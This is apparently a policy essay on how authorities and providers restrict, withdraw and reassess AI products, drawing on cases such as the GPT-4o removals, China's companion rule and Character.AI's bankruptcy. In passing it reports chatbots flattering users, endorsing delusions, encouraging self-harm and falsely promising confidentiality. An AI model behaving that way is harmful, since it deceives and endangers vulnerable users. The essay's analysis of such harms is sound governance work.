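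An executive order of June 2026 sets out an arrangement for developers to show the government their most advanced models before release. The order calls this voluntary, and a second Just Security analysis argues that making it mandatory would have required a statute. But Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary route. The administration reportedly settled the details in early August but declined to publish them, according to Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, notes that it remains unclear even which models the arrangement covers.

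### Lawsuits by the states

American states have gone to court, a slower and much more public route. At least eight sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws in October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026), an Associated Press report. The states allege that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to kill themselves, and that OpenAI misled the public about its safety testing. OpenAI replied that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and keeps improving them.

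Laws of this kind generally let a state seek financial penalties and an injunction, which can order a company to change a product without banning it. Texas sued separately later that month, seeking to bar minors from ChatGPT and impose stricter oversight and penalties, according to International Business Times UK's *Texas AG Accuses OpenAI of Failing to Protect Children* (2026). An age limit would be a restriction in the strict sense, but it would depend on OpenAI being able to tell who is under 18, just as the export order depended on nationality.

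To prove deception in court, a state has to show that the company made misleading claims. This is easier than an epidemiologist's task of estimating how many people the chatbot made ill. The state can also demand internal documents before trial, so it may see records that independent researchers can't. The company can answer the evidence and appeal, which Anthropic's customers could hardly do in June.

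Lawsuits can take years. Many states sued Meta in October 2023, and in August 2026 it agreed to stronger child-safety measures on Facebook and Instagram as part of an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state. An AI product will change many times in three years, which is already an issue in the new cases. The allegations may all concern events before August 2026, when OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers, although the states doubt that the current version is any safer. A court could avoid ruling on an obsolete chatbot by ordering a measure that applies to every version, such as an age check that an outside tester has verified.

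### Bills that would let the government block models

Congress could replace these improvised methods with a proper procedure. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious bills proposed by December 2026, none of which had become law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have advanced models evaluated and let the government block dangerous ones.

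- The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. Like MONITOR, it relies on independent organisations to do the checking.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. Models would have to meet official safety standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties.

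Only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican backer. It would almost immediately give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers to halt a model, but most of its other measures would not take effect for 18 months. That order is risky because the government could stop a model well before it had standards for deciding when to do so.

In September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that an earlier Senate draft would also have let the government block unsafe models, but would have overridden state AI laws. The three December bills leave stronger state laws in place, which is probably an advantage for dealing with harms that appear in use. The bills focus on what a model can do at release, and a chatbot that slowly comes to agree with a user's delusions could pass a test of whether it helps with cyberattacks or weapons. Until a federal regulator also looks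 at products in use, the states may be the only authorities pursuing that kind of harm.

### Speed, proof and appeal

The existing powers differ most in what an authority has to prove and how quickly it can act.

| Power | What the authority needs | Speed | Appeal | Restriction short of a ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US agency rule (M-25-21) | Missing safeguards | A year to comply, then no fixed period | No rights for the public | Yes, one AI function at a time |
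| AI Act, Article 79 | A breach of the Act | 15 working days at most after the finding | National courts | Yes |
| AI Act, Article 93 | A "necessary and appropriate" step | No fixed period | EU courts | Yes |
| FDA order on a device | Reasonable probability of serious harm or death | Immediate | Hearing within ten days, then courts | Yes, including repairs |
| Data protection order | A breach of data law, or a likely one | Can be immediate | Courts | Yes |
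| US export control | No published standard in the 2026 case | Hours | Very limited | In principle, if the provider can sort its users |
| State consumer protection suit | Deceptive or unfair conduct | Often years | Full | Yes |

None of these tests compares a product's benefits with its harms. Even if a reassessment body showed convincingly that a companion chatbot leaves its heaviest users worse off, an authority would still have to show that this amounted to a breach, a deception or a security risk before it could act. European authorities can weigh benefits against harms to some extent when they choose a measure, because they must act proportionately, but only after they have found legal grounds to intervene.

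The fifth premise is therefore only partly true, which isn't enough to support the argument. Someone can usually restrict or remove an AI product, but seldom on the grounds a reassessment would provide. In health care, the payer can act directly on a judgement that a treatment isn't worth having. A public purchaser of AI could do the same if its contracts gave it the right to stop using a product. For consumer products, a legislature would have to create that power.

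### Copies, foreign services and dependent products

Even a well-designed power to restrict or remove a product has little effect once people have their own copies of the software. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download and run. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) explain in *Beyond the Binary* that nobody can recall the model after release, and that users can remove its safeguards by training it further. Releasing a corrected version also doesn't replace the copies people already have.

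Authorities can still act against the companies that make such models easy to use. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls can work if they apply at the right chokepoints. According to Lawfare, one American proposal would make companies liable for hosting Chinese models. The Treasury Secretary has said that sanctions are possible. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations have warned against broad restrictions on open models.

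How much this matters depends on the harm. Few lonely teenagers will install a large model on their own computer, so removing a harmful companion app from the main stores and hosts would protect most of the people at risk. A terrorist needs only one copy, so action against that danger has to come before the developer publishes the weights. R Street's *The Fable Fiasco* goes too far, for hosted models, in arguing that export controls can work only where there are physical chokepoints. Anthropic stopped supplying Fable within hours, although it couldn't separate foreign users from Americans.

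A service run from another country is harder to control than a domestic one, though easier than a downloaded copy. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority ordered the Chinese companies behind the DeepSeek chatbot to stop processing Italians' data, after they replied that they didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to them. When a company rejects its authority, a regulator has to rely on app stores, payment companies and internet providers inside its own territory, and a determined user can often get round any blocks they impose. The Italian order against OpenAI worked better because OpenAI wanted to keep doing business in Europe.

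Conversely, an order against a model can reach too far when other products are built on it. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026) reports that Legion's complaint described Fable as "integral to building and operating its platform". Legion's legal software had nothing to do with the cyberattacks that worried the government, but the order removed the model from every product at once. Anthropic's other models remained available, and a company in Legion's position could in principle switch to one, but it would then be running a different system-in-use that nobody had yet tested for the job.

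## What happens to users and institutions when an AI product is removed

The sixth premise of the argument for transfer is that removing a product does not do more harm than it prevents. A software company that loses access to a model can usually switch to another, but someone who confides in a chatbot every night can't replace it so easily. A family that a government system has wrongly flagged for fraud stays in debt after the system is removed. Companies and governments have removed enough AI products to give some idea of the harm removal does, though hardly anyone has measured it.

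In each of the five cases below, the provider made the final decision, and none of the decisions followed a published comparison of benefits and harms.

| What was removed | Harm alleged | Basis for the decision | Notice | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Flattery that encouraged anger and rash choices | Users' complaints | None | The previous version |
| GPT-4o, August 2025 | None given as a reason | A simpler menu | None | GPT-5, then GPT-4o again for paying users |
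| Character.AI's open-ended chat for under-18s, November 2025 | Self-harm and sexual conversations | Pressure from parents, press and regulators | About four weeks | Story and video features |
| GPT-4o, February 2026 | Delusions and deaths, in lawsuits | Low use, according to OpenAI | 15 days | Newer models |
| Companions on Doubao and Qwen, July 2026 | Emotional dependence | An unclear new rule | Under two weeks | A smaller app for Doubao users |

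### China's companion apps

China's first national rule on AI companions took effect on 15 July 2026. It covers services that imitate a human personality to offer continuing emotional interaction, according to a Japanese translation of the full text by the law firm シティユーワ法律事務所, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). Providers must not cater to users so heavily that the users become dependent, and must remind them of the time after every two hours of continuous use. They may not offer minors a virtual partner or relative.

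The rule does not ban companions for adults. Even so, ByteDance and Alibaba announced in early July that they would close user-built characters to all users of Doubao and Qwen, the country's two largest chatbots. Tencent had already closed its own on 30 June. The companies cited uncertainty, and *ByteDance, Alibaba Rile Users With End to Human-Like AI Agent Features* (Lv, 2026) reports that the authorities had not yet released specific standards. *字节阿里旗下豆包千问下架智能体 用户虚拟伴侣面临断连* (虎嗅网, 2026), from a Chinese business site, adds that users can coax even a character built as a tool into acting as a partner. Dropping the whole feature was the easiest way for an app with hundreds of millions of users to avoid the risk.

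The fines are capped at 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), so they can't have been the main worry. The authorities can also suspend new registrations or order a provider to end the service, which is a much bigger threat to a company of that size.

A rule meant to restrict companions therefore led to their withdrawal from the biggest apps. Some users had suggested narrower measures, such as checking everyone's identity or charging for access. The companies might have tried these if they had known what would count as compliance. Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* points out that the safety assessment the rule requires doesn't score emotional dependence as a separate category, so a provider has no agreed way to show that its characters are safe enough.

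Nobody has published how many people lost a companion. Doubao had 382 million monthly users in May 2026 and Qwen had 167 million, according to The Next Web's *Doubao's AI companions are gone*, but many of those users never had a companion. ByteDance's last count of user-built characters, more than 8 million, dates from 2024, when Doubao had only 26 million monthly users. The "millions" in the title of *China switched off millions of AI boyfriends overnight* (Stanciuc, 2026) is a plausible guess.

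Doubao stopped the characters on 15 July and left the old conversations readable for three months. When Qwen disabled its humanlike characters on 10 July, users lost their settings and past conversations. Article 16 of the rule requires providers to let users copy and delete their chat history, so The Next Web seems wrong to write that the rule gives people no right to take their data with them. However, Article 16 came into force five days after Qwen's shutdown.

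Copying a chat history doesn't preserve the character. *当一家 AI 陪伴公司死去* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, explains that a character's manner depends on its written description, the underlying model, the safety settings, and a memory system that picks out parts of old conversations. Users can't get new replies from a transcript. ByteDance directed Doubao users to Maoxiang, its separate companion app, where they could rebuild the character without its accumulated memory.

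Sixth Tone's *China's Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026) describes a woman named Chen, who modelled a Doubao character on her ex-boyfriend and exchanged more than 35,000 messages with it. She became addicted to the chats, and they made her cling to the past, but she still grieved when the feature was shut down. She tried Maoxiang, then paid for a new copy of the character on another platform, but neither felt the same. She would pay for the feature if Doubao reopened it.

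It is hard to say whether the shutdown helped or hurt Chen, who was plainly worse off that month but may be better off in a year. A student named Li, who had talked to her character for more than five hours a day, told Sixth Tone that it had pulled her out of a spiral of self-doubt. Just Security reports that some parents of young children felt relieved.

These are individual stories, and reporters naturally look for people who are upset. The Next Web also cites a survey of 612 Chinese users of companion apps, in which the more attached users were less lonely, but a one-time survey can't show whether the apps were the reason. ByteDance could have learned far more by asking a random sample of companion users, and similar people who had never had a companion, about their sleep, mood and loneliness before the shutdown and again three months later.

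The lack of published reasons also encouraged suspicion about the government's motives. ABC News' *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes a widespread suspicion that the government's real aim was for women to have more children. The suspicion may be unfounded, but a published assessment of the harm would have given people a better basis for debate.

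### GPT-4o, removed three times

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it flatter people and endorse their doubts, anger and impulses. Before release, tests had looked good and the few users who tried the update had liked it, although some expert testers felt something was slightly off. OpenAI began restoring the previous version three days later. Users had had little time to get attached to the update, and they already knew the model that replaced it.

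In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from its model menu the same day, without warning. People had been using GPT-4o for almost 15 months, and many complained that they had lost a friend or a way of working. Within about a day the company promised to bring it back for paying subscribers, but free users didn't get it back. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the sudden removal had been a mistake and promised plenty of notice next time.

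On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, giving users only 15 days' notice. The company said that just 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, and that it had worked on giving newer models the warmth people missed. Users protested again, but this time OpenAI did not reverse its decision.

Low use is a poor guide to how much a removal will hurt. Even 0.1% of ChatGPT's users could be several hundred thousand people, and those who still choose an old model six months after its successor arrives are probably the most attached to it.

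Users who disliked the change may still have benefited from it. In Transluce's tests, GPT-4o reinforced delusions much more often than the newest models did, so users who moved to a newer version of ChatGPT were probably safer in that respect.

### Character.AI's teenagers and their chats

Character.AI lets people talk to invented characters, and parents alleged that its chatbots had drawn children into sexual conversations and talk of self-harm. In October 2025 the company announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat by 25 November. Until then it limited their chats to two hours a day and planned to lower the limit gradually. This was the only one of the five removals with anything like the tapering doctors use for sedatives. Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* quotes the company as saying that its steps were in many respects "more conservative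 than our peers".

A year later, in October 2026, the company filed for bankruptcy protection. It still had about 12 million monthly users but was losing $8–9 million a month, according to 爱范儿, which cites Reuters. Computing was expensive, and lawsuits over children's safety and copyright added to the costs. Disney offered $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of the company's intellectual property. The service might close if no viable buyer appeared. Users could then export their data and delete their accounts, but the company did not promise that their characters would move anywhere else.

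Bankruptcy is a bad way to remove a harmful product, because the court's job is to get creditors as much money as it lawfully can. Character.AI's assets for sale or licence include its models, its training data and its users' private conversations, according to *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026). *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the conversations include those of 2.1 million minors. The auction was set for 1 December, and the only bidder the company had disclosed was formed a day before the company picked it.

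The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia oppose the sale of user data, arguing that Character.AI had promised never to sell it. In one consumer test, a chatbot posing as a therapist told the tester that anything they shared would stay "just between you and me".

Jones wants the court to pause the sale until it knows how the company built its models and whether the company had the right to use the data. The argument for selling quickly is that AI models soon lose value, so a delay leaves less money for everyone the company owes, possibly including families it has harmed. That is a fair reason to sell a brand or a licence promptly, but a much weaker one for selling a child's conversations about suicide, because the child can't make them private again. In China, Article 16 would bar a companion provider from passing such chats to a third party without clear consent, unless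 another law allowed it.

The teenagers lost access to open-ended chat in 2025, but the company kept their records. Many have probably stopped using the app and may never learn that they can delete those records.

### Systems that governments have cancelled

The decisions of a government's fraud detector can outlast it by years. In *Automating Public Services* (2022), the Data Justice Lab at Cardiff University examined 61 automated systems that public bodies in Australia, Canada, Europe, New Zealand and the United States had paused or cancelled. The most common reason was the agency's own doubt about whether the system worked. Lawsuits, protests and critical press coverage also contributed, often in combination.

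This is mildly encouraging for reassessment, since it suggests that agencies sometimes notice that a system is useless and stop using it. But an agency facing a discrimination lawsuit would also rather announce that the system was ineffective than that it was discriminatory.

Nari Johnson and colleagues studied 40 cases in *The Fall of an Algorithm*, a 2024 paper on why organisations abandon algorithms that cause or might cause harm. They found a common pattern in which someone discovers a harm, works out its cause and publicises it. An argument with the organisation follows, and it eventually decides to give up the system and shuts it down. The steps can repeat, and outside critics often do much of the early work. A system that its victims can't see, such as a tool that ranks job applicants, is therefore likely to survive longer than an equally harmful visible one.

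Most reported AI harms do not lead to a product being removed. *What Comes After Harm?* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025) classified the responses to 1,060 incidents in a public database of AI harms. The most common response, in 51% of cases, was a statement from whoever had caused the harm. Compensation appeared in 6% of cases, and only 4% ended with a company or agency discontinuing a product or feature.

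The 4% figure is very rough. A language model did most of the classifying and agreed with human coders on 87% of the actions they checked, so its errors could easily be as numerous as the discontinuations it counted. The database also relies on public reports, and companies often drop features without announcing them. But even if the true share were three times as high, removal would still be a rare response, which is a reason to worry less that reassessment would lead to endless bans.

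### What stays behind

Frimpong (2026), in *AI Debris*, describes what a withdrawn system can leave in an organisation. There are six kinds of residue:

- public distrust of the organisation
- responsibility for repairs that nobody accepts
- staff who can no longer do the job without the system
- records that still contain its classifications
- procedures that still assume its output
- people who have never had redress for its decisions

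Frimpong's two main cases differ greatly in how much is known about them. Between 2014 and 2017, Amazon developed a hiring tool that learned to mark down applications containing the word "women's", and the company abandoned the tool when it could not reliably remove the bias. The tool's scores may have shaped how recruiters judged people afterwards, but Frimpong concedes that no independent account shows this.

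The Dutch childcare benefits scandal is far better documented. From 2013 to 2019 the tax authority used a self-learning system to select benefit applications for fraud checks, with dual nationality as a risk factor. A parliamentary inquiry found that the authority had wrongly accused about 26,000 families, many of whom had to repay tens of thousands of euros. Youth protection services took more than 1,600 children from affected homes. The cabinet resigned in January 2021. Government reports from that year show that fewer than half of the recognised victims had received compensation.

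These harms are terrible, but removing the system caused hardly any of them. Officials put the families in debt while the system was running, and another year of it would have added more families. The distrust and corrupted records would also exist if the system had stayed. They are reasons to clean up after a withdrawal, but they don't support keeping the system.

Lost skills are different because they cause no visible harm until the system is removed. Suppose a benefits office has used automated assessment for six years and half its caseworkers joined during that time. When the system is removed, those caseworkers have to assess claims by hand, which they have never learned to do, and claimants wait longer or get worse decisions. An office can reduce this risk by having staff assess a small random share of cases without the system while it is still in use, which would also show how often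 the staff and the system disagree.

### A managed exit

The sixth premise depends a good deal on how severe the harm is, because carelessly withdrawing a mildly harmful product could cancel out the gain. In the earlier illustration, a chatbot caused 900 extra suicides a year, all among its million heaviest users. Withdrawing it would cause more deaths than another year of use only if it killed more than 900 people, or about one heavy user in 1,100, which is ten times the number of them who would normally die by suicide in a year. If the chatbot caused only nine extra deaths a year, withdrawal would be worse if it raised these users' normal suicide rate by a little over 10% for a year.

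**Notice** is the most obvious improvement on the cases above. China's rule requires providers to tell users before they end a companion service, but sets no minimum period. If a product is dangerous, a long notice period prolongs the harm. Three more months of the chatbot in the illustration would mean about 225 more deaths. The provider can avoid most of this harm by withdrawing the product in stages. It can close the product to new users and disable the risky function at once, give existing users a limited version for a few weeks, and keep their archive open for longer. Doubao handled the archive reasonably well, with three months of read-only access.

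**A substitute** has to serve the purpose people used the product for, which may not be the one the provider advertised. A benefits office needs trained staff before the shutdown. A lonely teenager who loses an AI companion may need a person to talk to more than a menu of interactive stories. Reviewers should also check the substitute itself. Just Security found that, under Maoxiang's privacy policy, the app "may" verify a user's age and a minor mode was largely optional.

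**Support for dependent users** was mostly missing from the five removals. Chen Yu, a doctoral researcher in Shanghai who studies AI companionship, told Sixth Tone that platforms should give people ways to mourn, save memories and move their characters. The first two are easy to provide. Moving a character is more doubtful when the character itself is the problem, because a faithful copy of one that feeds a delusion would keep feeding it on another platform. The provider also knows who its heaviest users are, and could write to them first, lower their daily limit gradually and offer to put them in touch with a counsellor. This should be voluntary where possible, since some people would be horrified to learn that the company had been tracking their hours of use.

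**Rules for data** have to let users keep or delete their conversations, but reviewers and injured families may need the same records as evidence. Frimpong's 13-step protocol for shutting down a system includes an early step to freeze its outputs and decision logs. An independent custodian could hold a sealed copy of the records for a fixed period and release parts of it only for legal claims or approved research. Users could still download or delete their conversations on the live service. Neither the sealed copy nor the data on the live service should be sold.

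**Review of past decisions** matters most in public services. Suppose a fraud detector scored 200,000 claims and flagged 10,000 of them. Ten reviewers each handling eight files a day would need 125 working days, or about six months, to check the flagged claims alone. They should start with people still losing money or facing eviction, and the agency should stop collecting the disputed debts during the review. Repair on this scale is possible. In May 2020, Australia's government promised to repay A$721 million to about 373,000 people after it gave up Robodebt, a scheme that used an unlawful method to calculate welfare debts automatically.

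The hardest part is getting organisations to do any of this. Frimpong acknowledges that the protocol asks them to name someone responsible and record what went wrong, which is the evidence a claimant's lawyer would want. Frimpong therefore expects it to work only if regulators or large purchasers insist on it and the law gives some protection to people who report failures honestly, as it does in aviation. The protection would have to be narrow. It could shield an engineer who admits a mistake from punishment, but the organisation should still have to compensate the people it harmed.

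### Does this reward dependence?

If reviewers are lenient with a product because its users would suffer without it, providers have a reason to make users dependent. A company could fill its app with characters that beg people not to leave, then cite users' distress as a reason not to withdraw it. This objection is serious, and it is stronger for AI than for medicines, because an AI company can change its product every week to make it harder to give up, and a drug company can't do that with a tablet.

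But dependence alone doesn't show that a product is bad; people with diabetes depend on insulin. A better test is whether users would have been better off never starting. If not, what they would lose is a real benefit of the product and belongs in the comparison. If they would have been better off, as may be true of Chen and her copy of an ex-boyfriend, they have a claim to a careful exit but not to having the product kept on sale.

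Timing also matters because withdrawal mostly causes distress once, while continued use causes harm every year and to new people. If a harmful app gains 100,000 dependent users a year, a reviewer who waits two years to spare the current users will have 200,000 more to look after. As with disinvestment in health care, sparing current users does not justify enrolling new ones.

The provider should also pay the costs of withdrawing its product. Each dependent user would then add to those costs, so dependence would become a financial liability for the company instead of protecting the product from removal. Character.AI shows why the money has to be set aside in advance. By the time a company is losing millions of dollars a month, it has nothing left to pay for counsellors, and its users' private information may be among the few things it can sell.

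### Where displaced users go

Removing an AI product protects its users only if what they do instead is safer. Suppose 60% of a harmful app's users move to another one and the rest stop. If the new app is equally risky, total harm falls by 40%. If it is twice as risky, harm rises by 20%, because 0.6 × 2 is 1.2. Reviewers will rarely know precisely how many users will switch or how risky the new app is, but they can find out which apps people are likely to try and test those first.

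Just Security notes that the largest companies in China shut down their AI characters almost overnight, while smaller apps kept running. The companies behind several other chatbots reported an influx of users from Doubao and Qwen and began asking for identification, according to Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* (2026). ID checks may make those apps safer for children than the ones they replaced. But teenagers can register with an adult's identity or phone number, and a small company may have fewer people watching for users in crisis than ByteDance had.

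Some users uploaded their old conversations to other apps to try to recreate an AI partner. Others could run an open-weight model at home, where no provider would notice a crisis. Those who do are likely to be among the most attached users, so even a small number of them could account for a large share of the remaining harm. This is another reason to offer the heaviest users help before the shutdown, while the provider can still reach them.

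## What a body that reassesses AI products would need

A provider closing a product can contact its heaviest users, but only somebody outside the company can require it to help them and check that it does. In the five removals described above, nobody was responsible for doing that or for comparing the products' benefits and harms. HTA gives such work to permanent institutions, and most of what they do has a workable equivalent for AI. The main problems are speed and access to evidence, because HTA bodies usually take months to complete a review and rely on companies for data.

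### From choosing a product to checking the result

| Function | In HTA | What has to change for AI products |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing what to review | Staff rank candidates by cost, doubtful benefit and alternatives | A signal of harm can move a product to the top within a day |
| Register | Some registries record which patient received which implant | Providers list each product's model, version, safeguards and main uses |
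| Company data | Companies submit evidence because they want funding | The body needs a legal right to logs, test results and old versions |
| Independent assessment | University teams review the evidence under contract | Permanent testers work with clinicians and statisticians |
| Public appraisal | A committee weighs the evidence and hears from companies and patients | The committee also hears from people harmed by products they don't use |
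| Decision | A payer or minister changes the funding | A regulator or public purchaser restricts, suspends or withdraws the product |
| Interim measures | Almost none, since drug regulators handle emergencies | One official can order a short, reversible restriction |
| Appeal | At NICE, it comes before the final guidance | It comes after the order, has a deadline, and leaves the restriction in force |
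| Funding | Mostly public money, with some company fees | Providers pay a levy based on user numbers, whether or not they are under review |
| Follow-up | Often missing | Logs show changes in use at once, but health effects take longer |

Most AI products have never had a first assessment, which makes it harder to say when a reassessment is due. *An operationalization framework for lifecycle health technology assessment* (Pichler, Boysen and colleagues, 2024) proposes "minimal trigger thresholds" for health technologies that change in small steps. During the first assessment, the people involved agree on an upper and a lower limit for each important outcome. If a modified product crosses either limit, someone has to notify the HTA body. The upper limit is included because a product that has improved a great deal may deserve wider use. For AI products without a first assessment, reviewers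 could set limits for a whole class, such as companion apps with more than a million users.

The body should probably leave new products to others, so that its reviews don't have to compete with first assessments, as NICE's did.

Data will be harder to get than in HTA, because a chatbot's provider already has its customers and gains little by cooperating. Pichler and colleagues note that many HTA bodies have no authority over products already on the market, so copying HTA's usual powers would not be enough. Assessors could examine users' conversations in a secure facility and take away only the results.

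For health AI, the Geneva organisation HealthAI is already setting up some of what such a body would need: a worldwide public directory of registered products and a worldwide early warning system for adverse events (Leal, Kohan and Yap, 2025, *AI Governance in Health*). Leal, Kohan and Yap also warn of a growing number of "wellness" apps that affect health but fall outside medical device rules. A directory of registered products would probably miss many of these apps.

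### Why assessors shouldn't make the decision

HTA usually separates assessment, appraisal and decision. Assessors establish what the evidence shows, a committee judges what the effects are worth, and a payer or minister decides what to do.

This division leaves assessors less tempted to make weak evidence sound strong than they would be if they also had to defend an unpopular decision in public. It also makes it easier to see whether people disagree about the evidence or about what it justifies. For instance, another measurement of how long bevacizumab delayed tumour growth couldn't have settled whether the delay justified the side effects.

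A body that reassesses AI products needs the same separation, for an additional reason. The people best able to test a chatbot have often worked for an AI company or may hope to, and they need to work closely with the provider's engineers. A committee without those ties can question their conclusions. Without the separation, one department can judge the evidence and act on it alone, as happened with the US export order of June 2026.

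In an emergency there isn't time for three groups to act one after another. A single official should be able to order an interim restriction, as long as it expires after a fixed period and the official has no vote on the decision that follows.

### Stop criteria, and who enforces them

Hill and colleagues insist that NICE should not become a safety regulator. In the UK that job belongs to the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) and other bodies. NICE would instead state in advance what will happen to its recommendation if someone else raises the alarm. For health AI with a large potential impact, the recommendation would cover four events:

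- the regulator withdraws its approval
- an authority issues a formal safety warning
- nobody carries out the agreed monitoring
- a hospital or supplier doesn't meet the conditions of use

This division of labour is sensible because if NICE and the MHRA both investigated an incident and disagreed, hospitals would have to guess which one to follow. The disadvantage is that NICE could be left waiting for a slow regulator. Monitoring helps with this, because a purchaser can see that a report hasn't arrived without having to prove that anyone was harmed.

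Hill and colleagues also want health service contracts to make it practical to suspend a product. They cite the World Health Organization's 2024 guidance on large multi-modal models, which can handle text, images and other data. According to that guidance, deployers may have a responsibility to suspend or withdraw such a model if continued use risks harm, even where no law requires it. This is reasonable, because a hospital may well notice a problem before any regulator does. But a hospital that has paid for three years and dismissed its typists will find it hard to act. It needs a contract that lets it stop without a penalty, and another way to get its letters written. Someone who uses a chatbot at home has no deployer to suspend it for them.

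Numerical stop criteria need more care, because chance alone can trigger them. In the earlier triage example, reviewers should withdraw the unrestricted tool if it causes more than 13 serious harms per 100,000 consultations. Suppose its true rate is 10 and reviewers check the figures every month. With about 83,000 consultations a month, they would expect eight or nine harms, and 11 would exceed the limit. Chance variation would produce 11 or more in about 22% of months, so a tool whose true rate is acceptable would have roughly a 95% chance of exceeding the limit at least once in a year.

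Reviewers should have two limits. One bad month should trigger an investigation, and perhaps a temporary restriction, while withdrawal should require either stronger statistical evidence or a specific fault that testers can reproduce. If reviewers instead waited for a full year's figures, they would almost never condemn this tool by mistake, but a dangerous tool would stay in use for that year.

### What the UK's commission recommended

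In September 2025 the MHRA set up the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026) to advise the government on future rules. It gathered evidence from more than 12,000 people and published its recommendations a year later. According to *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), the Commission wants the MHRA to authorise new AI models in stages. Hospitals would first use a model under close supervision, and the MHRA would authorise it more fully once it had performed safely. The Commission also wants continuous monitoring of AI devices in use and a way for the public to look up a device's safety record.

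HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* describes contracts that would set out which risks the manufacturer controls and which the hospital controls, so that frontline staff don't end up responsible for everything after a product arrives. Manufacturers would report declining performance and emerging risks, and those that broke the law could face fines. Health authorities would work together to make sure that patients who receive substandard care can get redress.

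The government accepted all 44 recommendations in October 2026 (MHRA, *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations*, 2026). The same day, the MHRA opened applications for the next phase of AI Airlock, its scheme for testing regulatory methods on real products (Health Research Authority, *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published*, 2026). This phase will focus on monitoring products after launch.

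These plans cover much of what reassessing health AI requires. Staged authorisation would still need a deadline, because without one a product could stay at an early stage indefinitely. It also depends on hospitals being able to supervise the models. Jennifer Dixon, who runs the Health Foundation, the Commission's research partner, called the health service's capacity to monitor AI "the real test".

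The plans would do much less for AI products in general. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare discussed AI sold directly to consumers, according to its *National AI Commission 3rd meeting public minutes*, but its remit was health care. Even some tools doctors use fall outside device law. HTN reports that the MHRA doesn't regulate certain products that only transcribe or summarise consultations for a clinician to check.

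### What NICE could do soon, and what would take longer

Hill and colleagues sort their 12 recommendations into three tiers by how easily NICE could adopt them. The ranking is their own judgement, and it covers only health AI.

| Tier | What NICE would do |
|---|---|
| Near term | Make companies justify what they compare the AI with; count running costs such as monitoring; assess the AI together with the people using it; disclose its limits |
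| After some piloting | Tie guidance to a version; plan how to collect evidence in the UK; make recommendations conditional; use a standard AI checklist |
| Longer term | Require a full specification of the system; require plans for managing changes; count the costs of purchasing and security; build a team with the necessary expertise |

The easiest changes improve the first assessment, and the ones that reassessment depends on come later. Tying guidance to a version is in the middle tier, but NICE can't do it until someone has specified what that version contains, and the specification is in the last tier. Hill and colleagues call the specification foundational to many of their other recommendations.

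They put it last because suppliers don't yet provide the information consistently. A body with a legal right to demand that information could move faster than NICE on this point, but a new body would find it no easier than NICE does to build a team.

### The chatbot case, day by day

Suppose a body with these functions exists, and the invented chatbot described earlier has 100 million users, a million of whom use it for more than three hours a day. The body has decided in advance to open a review if ten clinicians report the same pattern within a month. All these figures are invented.

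| Day | What happens | Could ordinary HTA keep up? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Signal: a tenth psychiatrist reports a patient whose delusions grew over weeks of conversation | No |
| 1 | The duty official orders the provider to preserve its logs and recent versions | No |
| 2–4 | Testers hold 1,000 long simulated conversations. The chatbot endorses a delusion in 30% of them with its memory on and 5% with it off | No |
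| 5 | Interim restriction: after hearing the provider, the official orders it to switch off the memory for the heaviest users for 60 days | No |
| 6 | Data demand: the provider has 14 days to supply usage records, internal tests and past experiments. Forty other apps on the same model have to run the same test | No |
| 20–50 | Assessment: assessors compare the usage records with hospital records | Only with preparation |
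| 51–61 | The assessors publish their report, and anyone can comment | Yes, if it shortens the consultation |
| 62 | The committee meets in public | Yes |
| 64 | Decision: the regulator keeps the memory off for these users until a repaired version passes | Yes |
| 64–106 | Exit: users can download what the chatbot remembered, and those who want a counsellor are put in touch with one | Yes |
| 94 | A panel rules on the provider's appeal | Yes |
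| 245 | Follow-up: the body checks admissions, use and switching | Yes |

The first week matters most. In the earlier illustration, this chatbot caused 900 extra suicides a year among its heaviest users, or 75 a month. About 675 of these deaths would occur during a nine-month assessment with no interim restriction. If switching off the chatbot's memory removed the danger, doing so on day 5 would reduce that number to about 12.

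The restriction could hurt some users, because a companion that suddenly forgets them may feel like a bereavement. The provider should therefore explain the change in advance, even if only by a few hours, and keep the stored memories so it can restore them if the suspicion proves wrong.

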